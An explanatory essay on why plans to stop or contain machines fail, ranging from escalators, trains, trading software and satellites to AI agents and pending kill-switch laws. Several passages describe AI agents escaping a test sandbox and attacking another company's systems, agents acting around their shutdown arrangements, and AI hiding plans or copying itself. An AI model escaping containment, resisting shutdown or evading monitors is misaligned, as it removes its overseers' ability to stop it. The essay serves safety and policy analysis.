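# Why plans to shut down or contain capable machines fail

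## What a plan to stop or contain a machine consists of

People who run dangerous machinery usually keep some way to shut it down, such as a red button beside an escalator, an emergency shutdown system in a refinery, or an alarm handle in a train. When someone worries about a machine, and lately about artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, the common reply is that people can shut it down if it turns dangerous. That reply is often right, but it assumes that people will see the danger in time, that they can reach the machine's parts, and that stopping it does no more harm than letting it run.

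The mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the assumption about time in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that steering a machine away from disaster is a feedback process, and that a control that could change its course is useless to an operator who lacks the information to tell that he should use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his own position. When a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The same problem can arise without a clever machine, as when a bottle factory run for maximum output bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

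*Can we just pull the plug?*, an advocacy page on superhuman AI from If Anyone Builds It, disputes the assumption about reach. Switching off a phone does nothing to the AI model behind the app, which runs in a company's datacentre, and companies are slow to shut down services that earn revenue. The page adds that a smarter-than-human system would hide its plans and could have copies running elsewhere before its operators noticed anything. It argues for this prediction but does not test it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt machines, recounts a counterexample to the claim about revenue. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. So a company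 will turn off its own paying service, at least under a government order.

### Six links

Between a danger and a machine safely at rest lie six steps. All of them have to work.

1. Notice. A person or an instrument has to detect the danger and recognise it for what it is.
2. Decide. Someone with the authority to stop the machine, or an automatic rule, has to settle on stopping it.
3. Deliver the command. The order has to get from whoever decided to the device that will carry it out.
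4. Act physically. Something has to open a breaker, close a valve, press a brake against a wheel or cut off a program's access.
5. Reach a safe state, meaning a condition in which the stopped machine does no further harm.
6. Stay stopped, and check. The machine must not start again by itself, and someone has to confirm that it has really stopped.

Failures at the two ends of this chain are easy to overlook because the hardware in the middle gets most of the attention. Just before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them. The escalator stopped once a transit employee intervened, but the man died ten days later. A failure at the other end happens after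 the machine has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train, which had been stationary for hours, rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

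We can infer little about the other links in a plan from good evidence about one, so people who predict a successful shutdown need a separate argument for each link. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same demand of people who predict catastrophe, asking them to argue for each step from a first failure to the point where recovery is no longer possible.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each link works 95% of the time and the links succeed or fail independently of one another. The chance that all six work is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

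0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or about 74%.

A plan with six links fails about one time in four even if each link works 95% of the time. Perfecting one link raises the plan's success rate only from 74% to 77%. For the whole plan to work 95% of the time, each link has to work about 99.1% of the time.

Independence is an assumption that the 95% figures do not support. If the links never fail on the same occasion, their failure rates add up and the plan works only 70% of the time. If they always fail together, it works 95% of the time. Shared failures can therefore improve the average, but whether that makes the plan better depends on which occasions they fall on.

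In an invented plant, nine in ten demands (occasions on which a protective device has to act) are routine, and the tenth comes during a fire. Each link works 99% of the time on routine days, but only 59% of the time in the fire, with its smoke, burnt cables and frightened staff. Every link still averages 95%, and the plan as a whole succeeds on about 85% of demands, which is better than if the links failed independently. In the fire, however, it succeeds only about 4% of the time. Backups are vulnerable in the same way, because one shared cause can disable several of them at once, which engineers call common-cause failure.

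### Stopping, destroying, containing

Stopping a machine means halting, disabling or destroying it while it is running. Containing it means limiting what it can reach or affect while it keeps running.

Destruction is the irreversible kind of stop. Sometimes it is the only kind available. Nobody can switch off a solid-fuel rocket, so when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, range-safety officers blew up its two boosters, which were still flying. A destroyed machine cannot restart, which satisfies much of the sixth link. But acting on a false alarm then means losing the whole machine, which gives people reason to hesitate, and the destruction may also eliminate evidence of what went wrong.

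Containment has to hold for as long as the machine runs, whereas a shutdown mechanism has to work only when someone uses it. Containment can also fail without anyone noticing. Most plans use both, relying on containment to give people time to shut the machine down.

In July 2026, containment failed but a stop still worked. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, AI systems that act through software tools with little human supervision. It had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet. By Perez's account, they found a way to communicate and broke out, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face, which was not part of OpenAI's plan, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This was a loss of control, meaning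 that an AI system operated outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A system that does this is called a rogue AI.

### What engineers ask of a stopping device

A stopping device is idle nearly all the time, so a fault can stay hidden until someone needs the device. Engineers therefore rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when called on. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and a technician tests the device every T years and repairs any faults, each fault goes undiscovered for half a test interval on average. The device is then broken for about λT/2 of the time, which is roughly its probability of failure on demand. With one fault every fifty years and a test every year, this is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or one failure in a hundred demands. If the technician tests the same hardware only every five years, it fails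 on about one demand in twenty.

The figure covers the device but not the people around it. Even a perfect stop button on the escalator at Davis station would have made no difference for twenty minutes.

Any device can fail in several ways, called failure modes. A shutdown valve can stick open, or close too slowly to matter. Designers cannot remove every fault, but they can often choose how a fault affects the machine. A fail-safe device is one in which a fault leads to the safe state. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods and ends the chain reaction. Perez notes that chemical plants commonly follow the same principle, with loss of power or signal driving the process towards shutdown. This protects only against faults that the designers have made lead to the safe state, and it requires a safe state that the machine can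 reach quickly. An airliner in flight has none until it lands. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect at once but let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing.

The electrical standard EN 60204-1 classifies stops for industrial machinery by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists the three categories. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt with the power on, then cuts the power. Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

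A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, like pulling the plug. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has stopped. This suits a heavy spinning drum, which would coast without power but which a powered motor can brake. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* allows Categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but rules out Category 2, which leaves the machine with the power it would need to move again. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article on the American standard NFPA 79, puts emergency stops only in Category 1. Allowing both categories seems more sensible, because an immediate cut leaves fewer things to go wrong where coasting is harmless.

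### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, each with a typical case: the escalator, the process plant, the railway and the AI agent. Difficulty rises unevenly from the escalator to the agent, and he does not rank the plant against the railway because each is hard in a different way.

Anyone on an escalator can see the hazard and may press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe. Still, an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet, and Washington's transit authority kept its buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

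Operators cannot safely shut down a process plant all at once, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. A sudden halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that they wanted to prevent. They have to bring the plant down in a fixed order, through several protective layers. This takes trained people, which limits who may order a shutdown. Under a California refinery rule that followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the power to order it, so a worker who sees a danger may have to persuade the operator to act.

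A plan to stop a train has to account for other trains on the line, because a halted train is an obstacle to the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the rear guard of a stalled train to go back along the track for at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he came to a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and then go forward cautiously, and he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. This is another example of fail-safe design, carried out by procedure. Modern passenger alarms are also designed with the train's surroundings in mind. If a passenger pulls one between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get out safely.

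AI agents present all these difficulties at once. Their activity runs across models, software tools, cloud services and other companies' systems, so halting it in one place may leave it running in another. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the computers can each stop part of the activity, but according to Perez's analysis, none of them can stop all of it. Tasks the agent has scheduled and instructions it has sent remain active after it stops, so a clean stop requires cancelling each of them.

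Agents also differ from the other three cases because they can respond to the plan for stopping them. Escalators and plants cannot, and a train resists its brakes only through momentum. A capable agent can form a model of the arrangements for stopping it and act around them. A 95% success record against inert machines reflects how often a link fails by chance, so it may not hold for an agent that can wait for a failure or cause one. It may still be possible to stop such an agent. As Perez points out, a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program executes it, and people can halt that program by revoking its credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

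### Most stops work

Routine stops of known machines on known premises usually succeed. Staff halt escalators, lathes and trains every day, and these stops go unreported. After the man's death at Davis station, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Although both cases involved the same machine, two cases cannot prove that the campaign made the difference. To explain why stops fail, it helps to ask how far a new plan departs from the ordinary conditions of a routine stop: a familiar hazard, a machine in one place, people on the spot who may act, and a safe state that everyone already knows.

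AI seems to differ from them a good deal. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of harm from a public database, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, no stop occurred. This doesn't mean that 80% of attempted stops failed, because the database collects harms, so a stop that came early enough to prevent one would leave no entry, and "no stop" includes cases where nobody tried. The breakdown of what was missing is more useful. In most cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, some practical means of intervening existed but nobody had clear authority to use it. In most cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means was missing.

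## Noticing the danger and deciding to stop

A stop has to come soon enough. The time people take to detect a danger, plus the time they take to decide, plus the time the stop itself takes, must be less than the time the harm needs to become irreversible:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(irreversible)

The hazard usually fixes the right-hand side, so a plan can only reduce the left-hand side. How much a delay matters depends on how the harm grows. If it grows at a steady rate, each minute of delay adds the same amount of harm. If it doubles every 10 minutes, as it might with self-copying software, it grows by a factor of 2^4.5 ≈ 22.6 in 45 minutes. Someone who checks after the first 10 minutes sees only two copies instead of one, and may reasonably conclude that there is no hurry.

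Suppose that such software starts on one computer and doubles the number infected every ten minutes, and that technicians can clean up at most 1,000 computers. The outbreak reaches that size in about 100 minutes. An alarm set to sound at 100 infected computers goes off after 66 minutes, which leaves 33 minutes to respond. If managers take 25 minutes to decide and technicians take 15 to cut the network, the outbreak will have reached 1,600 computers, too many to clean up. If the alarm had sounded at 50 computers, they would have had 43 minutes, and the same response would have succeeded. Doubling the number of computers that technicians can clean up would also add ten minutes, but would presumably cost more.

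Some dangers develop without any moment that would obviously set off an alarm. Perez describes an AI assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step seems to justify stopping it. He cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. That is plenty of warning for an automatic rule, but perhaps not for a person if the agent takes those steps within seconds.

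### When stopping pays

Detecting a possible danger does not settle whether to stop, because stopping costs something too. If p is the probability of harm, L the loss and C the cost of the stop, stopping pays when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L.

If a stop costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 1%, assuming the stop always works. If it works only 74% of the time, like the six-link plan with independent links at 95% each, the threshold rises to about 1.35%.

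Someone who stops the machine whenever the danger just reaches 1% will stop it needlessly 99 times in 100. The hundred stops cost $1 billion and prevent one loss of $1 billion, so the policy breaks even. But colleagues will remember the 99 false alarms, and a manager who expects to answer for them has a reason to wait until the probability of danger is far above 1%.

People also disagree about p, the probability of harm. If an engineer puts it at 5% and her manager puts it at 0.2%, she expects a loss of $50 million and he expects one of $2 million. Given those estimates, she is right to support a $10 million stop and he is right to oppose it. If both must agree to the stop, the machine runs until the manager's estimate passes 1%. If either may act alone, the engineer stops it now. More evidence would help to settle the dispute, but only if it arrives while a stop can still work.

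A company also has less reason to stop when others would bear part of the loss. Suppose it pays the whole $10 million for the stop but would bear only $200 million of the $1 billion loss, because the rest falls on neighbours, customers or the state. Stopping is then in the company's own interest only if the probability of the loss is above 5%, rather than 1%. Between 1% and 5%, the company does best for itself by carrying on, even if it estimates the danger correctly and everyone else would want it to stop.

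A clear rule does not remove these pressures. Pilots whose approach to a runway is unstable are supposed to break off the landing and go around. Perez cites a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation which found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Going around always takes extra time and fuel, while most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, so pilots probably come to believe from experience that the rule is too strict.

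### Davis station

Weighing the consequences should not have delayed the riders who passed the trapped man at Davis station. Stopping the escalator would have inconvenienced a few riders, and leaving it running risked the man's life. The law did not require them to get permission, and a sign marked the red button.

Braddish reported in *Escalator accident*, a news report on the surveillance video, that more than a dozen people walked past the man. According to the newspaper account that Perez cites, they used the staircase beside the escalator. Two of them pulled at him briefly and then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

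The two people who pulled at the man had noticed that something was wrong and decided to help, but they did not connect the trouble with the stop button, so indifference does not explain why they failed to press it. Perez also cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The comparison is loose, because a conflict is easier to recognise than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn, but it suggests that doing nothing is not the norm.

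WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that in the July accident on the same escalator, the person ahead of the trapped woman pressed the stop button. The woman escaped with a hand injury. The transit authority praised the rider, and its spokesperson reminded the public in Elevator World's *MBTA escalators incident resulting in man's death sees second mishap* (2026) that anyone may press the button. This rule lets people act quickly once they think of the button, but it makes no particular person responsible for pressing it.

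### Knight Capital

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while paid professionals were watching the screens. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

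Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July the firm installed new code on them in stages, but a technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a routine Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the routine.

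From 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began trading and kept going after it had filled the orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in a holding account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or sound alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

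So they looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders arriving at those servers then set off Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router for a few minutes would only have reduced trading revenue and annoyed some customers, so the staff had good reason to disconnect it before they understood the fault, but they had no instructions to do so. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Knight had no written procedure for responding to a serious incident.

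An automatic limit would have acted much faster than any person could. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If they grew at an even rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. A limit that low might also have halted trading on ordinary mornings, but a $200 million limit would still have acted within a minute and a half. Knight knew how to build one, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. It had also had a warning the previous October, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not ask whether others had the same weakness.

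### Safety devices that workers bypass

Factories often have the automatic stop that Knight lacked. An interlock, for example, halts a machine whenever someone opens its guard, so nobody has to notice the danger or decide to stop. But people can bypass an interlock by taping down its switch or fixing a spare key into its lock, and then someone has to notice and decide again.

Workers often bypass the protective devices on their machines. In a 2006 survey by the German accident insurers, respondents estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of these devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The figure is twenty years old and based on estimates, so it indicates the scale of the problem rather than today's rate.

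Workers usually bypass interlocks to keep up production. Suppose a machine jams ten times a shift, and stopping it properly takes two minutes each time. A worker who bypasses the interlock saves twenty minutes a shift. If reaching into the running machine carries a one in 100,000 chance of serious injury, and the worker does it 2,200 times a year, the yearly risk is about 2.2%. Four workers in five would get through ten years unhurt. Each year without an injury would make the interlock seem more of a nuisance, and a supervisor who judges the shift by its output would notice the extra pieces but not the risk.

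The interlock may still be well worth its cost by the threshold calculation. With labour at $30 an hour, each proper stop costs $1, and if an injury costs $500,000 in total, each reach into the running machine carries an expected loss of $5. But the worker feels the lost time on every jam and almost never sees the loss it prevents. Punishing workers for bypassing the interlock doesn't change that. A machine that jams less, or that restarts in ten seconds, removes most of the reason to bypass it.

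### When nobody knows who is attacking

Governments also have difficulty because the right response to an attack can depend on who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research institute RAND ran four times. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

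Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. The United States would want China's help in shutting down an AI loose on the world's computers, but asking for that help would be foolish if China had launched the attack. Officials who find both explanations plausible are likely to wait for better evidence while the attack continues. Participants therefore asked for faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan drawn up before any crisis.

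Many of them also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, given how far the agents had spread. The scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so their opinion is little evidence of how likely such an outcome is. The finding about identity seems more reliable, but defenders can block an intruder without knowing whose it is, as Hugging Face did when it shut out OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They need a name only for measures aimed at the attacker, such as retaliation or a request for help.

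### What was missing in recorded AI incidents

Perez's incident data give some idea of which of these failures are common with AI. He started with 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 to 2026, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the rest without access to each other's answers. They classified AI as central to the harm in 1,213 incidents. For each of these, they recorded what had stopped the system: a technical cutoff, a decision by a company, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court, a government agency, or nothing. They also assessed whether stopping the system would have been feasible and, if so, what was missing.

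Roughly 80% of the incidents had no stop, usually because nobody had the means or the legal authority to intervene. This evidence suggests that the Davis station failure, in which nobody pressed a button within reach, is not typical for AI. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was more often legal or institutional than technical across the whole set, although the opposite was true for vehicles, robots and agents.

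The codings deserve some caution. The two models chose the same answer on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but that sounds better than it is. Since most incidents fall under "nothing", two coders would agree much of the time by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates. On feasibility and what was missing, the models agreed on only 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. The breakdown by type of harm, the result lawmakers would most want to use, is therefore based on the weaker coding.

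Coders can also agree on a wrong answer. Two language models trained on much of the same text may misread a news story in the same way, which would be a common-cause failure in the coding. News stories often omit how an episode ended, and a coder who finds no mention of a stop may record that there was none. Perez set the rules for resolving disagreements after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. The study is a preprint, so its 80% is best read as "a large majority of reported incidents".

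Unexpectedly, stops were more common the more autonomous the system was. This may be because a company can recall a fleet of robot cars more easily than anyone can withdraw a deepfake that strangers have already copied.

### Laws about stopping AI

If missing authority is the most common gap, legislators could in principle fill it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again.

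The European Union's AI Act goes further than most laws by requiring providers of high-risk systems to build them so that a human overseer can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Companies that use such a system must suspend it when they have reason to think that it poses a risk. As Perez points out, the Act leaves open who may order a halt, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the halt comes too late or proves unjustified. An employee who has to work those questions out during an emergency has less time to decide whether to stop the system.

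The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government order companies to stop their AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence chief, and a company that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company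 would carry out the stop itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

The weak point is timing, because Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes warning signs, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody has been hurt. But unintended conduct that shows neither those signs nor any other loss of control would count only once it had killed ten people or done $100 million of damage. A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss would not be enough for an order, even if stopping cost less than the expected loss of $10 million.

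Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, 480 times as long as Knight Capital's 45 minutes. Officials might learn of it sooner some other way, but they could not rely on that. According to the Al Bayan news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, Governor Gavin Newsom's plan would cut California's own 15-day deadline to 48 hours for dangerous incidents and 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. The state could order a shutdown if the company could not or would not act.

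The House bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would therefore cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. This seems a serious gap, since a developer is likely to run its most capable and least understood models in tests first.

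The dispute over costs also arose in the Senate over a separate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models and let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a request that a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed that a committee study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because this could cause more delay.

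Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. He wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have a new opportunity when they take control of Congress in January, perhaps with some Republican help, but President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

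## Commands and stopping devices that fail in the emergency

Even when people decide promptly to stop a machine, the stop can fail if the emergency has changed the conditions it depends on. The machine may be moving too fast for the brake, or the network that carries the order may itself have failed. People who have only seen the stop work in calm conditions may not learn that it can fail until they need it.

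### A runaway train in Ohio

On 15 May 2001 the freight locomotive CSX 8888 pulled 47 cars out of a yard near Toledo, Ohio, with nobody on board, and ran 66 miles in just under two hours. The fullest account is *Unmanned Train Movement* (2001), an internal memo from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator. The local television station WTOL also obtained the memo and confirmed its contents.

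The engineer (driver) was moving the cars from one track to another. Crews doing this work normally leave the air hoses between the locomotive and the cars unconnected, so only the locomotive had working brakes. He was travelling at 11 mph when he saw a switch ahead in the wrong position and realised he could not stop before reaching it on the wet rails.

He fully applied the locomotive's own brake. He also applied the automatic brake, which normally works the brakes on every car, but without the hoses it had no effect on them. Then he tried the dynamic brake, which turns the locomotive's motors into generators that resist the wheels' motion. The throttle controls the strength of this brake, so he moved it to its highest position. But he had not moved the selector fully into braking mode, so the motors kept driving the wheels, now at full power. The diesel engine speeds up in much the same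 way in either mode, and at low speed he could have quickly told which mode he was in only by checking the load meter. He believed that three brakes were slowing the train, but only the locomotive's own brake was working.

He climbed down at about 8 mph, ran ahead and moved the switch seconds before the train reached it. By then the train had sped up to about 12 mph. When he tried to climb back on, it dragged him some 80 feet before he let go.

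The locomotive had a device called an alerter, designed to stop the train if the engineer collapsed or left. If the engineer does not respond to it about every 40 seconds, it applies the brakes and cuts the engine's power. However, the alerter is disabled whenever the pressure in the locomotive's brake cylinders reaches 20 pounds per square inch, presumably because its designers assumed that a locomotive with its brake on was already under control. The engineer had fully applied this brake, which produced enough pressure to disable the alerter. According to the memo, the alerter would have stopped the train if he had not applied the brake.

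Other people then had to stop the train from outside. The brakeman and a colleague, who feared that the engineer had suffered a heart attack, drove to the next road crossing, but the train passed at about 18 mph, too fast for them to board. An hour into the run, the dispatcher switched the train towards a siding where staff had fixed a portable derail, a device that forces wheels off the rail. The train knocked the derail off the track and kept going. The failure may have been fortunate, because CBS News reported that the cargo included weed killer and other flammable chemicals. An eyewitness in *CSX 8888 The story*, a forum post, thought that a derailment there would have caused a hazardous-materials disaster beside a major highway.

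Farther south, at Dunkirk, the crew of another train uncoupled their locomotive and waited in a siding. The runaway passed at about 2:05 p.m. and they chased it, coupling to its last car at 51 mph. They applied their dynamic brake gradually to avoid pulling the train apart. Dynamic brakes generally work best above 40 mph and do little below 10 mph, so this one slowed the train at first but could not easily have stopped it. Once the train had slowed to 11 mph, Jon Hosfeld, a CSX trainmaster, ran alongside the front locomotive, climbed aboard and closed the throttle, and the train quickly stopped. Inspectors found that its brake shoes had worn away completely.

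The train was moving at 8 mph when the engineer climbed down. At 51 mph it had about 40 times as much kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed, and was much harder to stop. The stop succeeded because the second locomotive had its own crew, power and brakes, so it depended on CSX 8888 only for a coupling on the last car.

The FRA considered a repeat unlikely because the engineer had made a series of errors. Its spokesman called the incident "somewhat of a fluke" in a wire story republished a year later by BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, and investigators saw no need to order changes to CSX's procedures. They were probably right that the same series of errors was unlikely to recur. But the alerter would also be disabled if an engineer braked hard and then fell ill with the throttle open. The memo explains this feature but doesn't propose changing it.

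### A satellite that stopped accepting commands

Galaxy 15, a television satellite orbiting out of physical reach 22,300 miles above the Pacific, stopped responding to its owner, Intelsat, at 09:48 Universal Time on 5 April 2010, according to Denig, Green and colleagues (2010), in *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly*. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, reported that it also stopped sending data about its own condition and began to drift east. Its powerful transmitter kept working and threatened to interfere with the signals of other satellites as Galaxy 15 passed them.

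Operators normally switch off a satellite's transmitter by radio, which assumes that a satellite able to transmit can also receive commands. The fault on Galaxy 15 disabled the command link but left the transmitter running. At first this did not seem very serious, because customers were still getting their television and Intelsat had time to bring in a spare satellite. A worse fault that also cut power to the transmitter might have caused neighbouring satellites less trouble. ADEOS-II, a research satellite that NASA compares with Galaxy 15, lost its whole power system in 2003 and was never recovered, but without power it could not interfere with its neighbours' signals.

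Galaxy 15's designers had provided one way to regain control, a command unit that would reset if it lost power. But the power supply that kept the transmitter running also kept the command unit from resetting. The battery would drain only after the satellite lost its orientation towards the Earth. The Secure World Foundation (2011), a space-policy organisation, told a United Nations committee that the battery ran out on 23 December, 262 days after the failure. The command unit then reset, the satellite began accepting commands again, and Intelsat put it into a safe mode.

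Investigators settled on a discharge of static electricity as the cause, after Intelsat ruled out the burst of solar activity that people in the industry had first suspected. SpaceNews reported that new software would help the satellite respond to commands after a similar discharge and would switch off the transmitter if no specified command arrived from the ground for 21 days. The transmitter would have switched off around 26 April if that timer had been in place from the start. The drawback is that a three-week loss of the command link would now cut off customers even if the satellite was causing no interference.

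### Locked out of Facebook

On 4 October 2021 Facebook lost its network, and its engineers found that they needed the network to repair it. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that someone doing routine maintenance had issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network linking its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A checking program should have blocked it but had a bug.

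An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which give other computers the addresses of its sites, were programmed to withdraw from service if they could not reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a fault, because users can go to another. But the backbone was down, so every location withdrew at once.

The engineers had a separate emergency route into the data centres, but it was down too, and many of their diagnostic tools relied on the missing name servers. They had to send people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them at the door and at the equipment. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Facebook argued that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That seems reasonable for a website, but the same delay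 in reaching a machine that was doing growing harm could allow far more damage. One expert quoted in *Communications of the ACM* was more alarmed that a single command could take down the whole network once one checking program had failed.

### The Chernobyl emergency button

In these cases, the stop command either did not get through or had no effect. At Chernobyl, the command got through and may have set off the accident.

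At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl's Unit 4 pressed the emergency button, which sends control rods into the reactor to stop the chain reaction. Three seconds later, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, instruments signalled that power was rising dangerously fast. According to the operating log, there were severe shocks, and the rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

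In a chain reaction, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Reactivity is zero when the reaction's power is steady, positive when power is rising and negative when it is falling. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so lowering them should make reactivity negative. Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. They used graphite to slow the neutrons, which helps them split uranium, and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but steam absorbed fewer, so boiling could raise reactivity and produce more heat and more steam.

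The rods had a related weakness. A length of graphite, called a displacer, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When operators raised the rod, the displacer took its place and kept water out, so that moving the rod had a larger effect on reactivity. With the rod fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre-tall core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. As the rod came down, graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the bottom of the core rose before the absorber could reduce it. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and they call this effect "positive scram".

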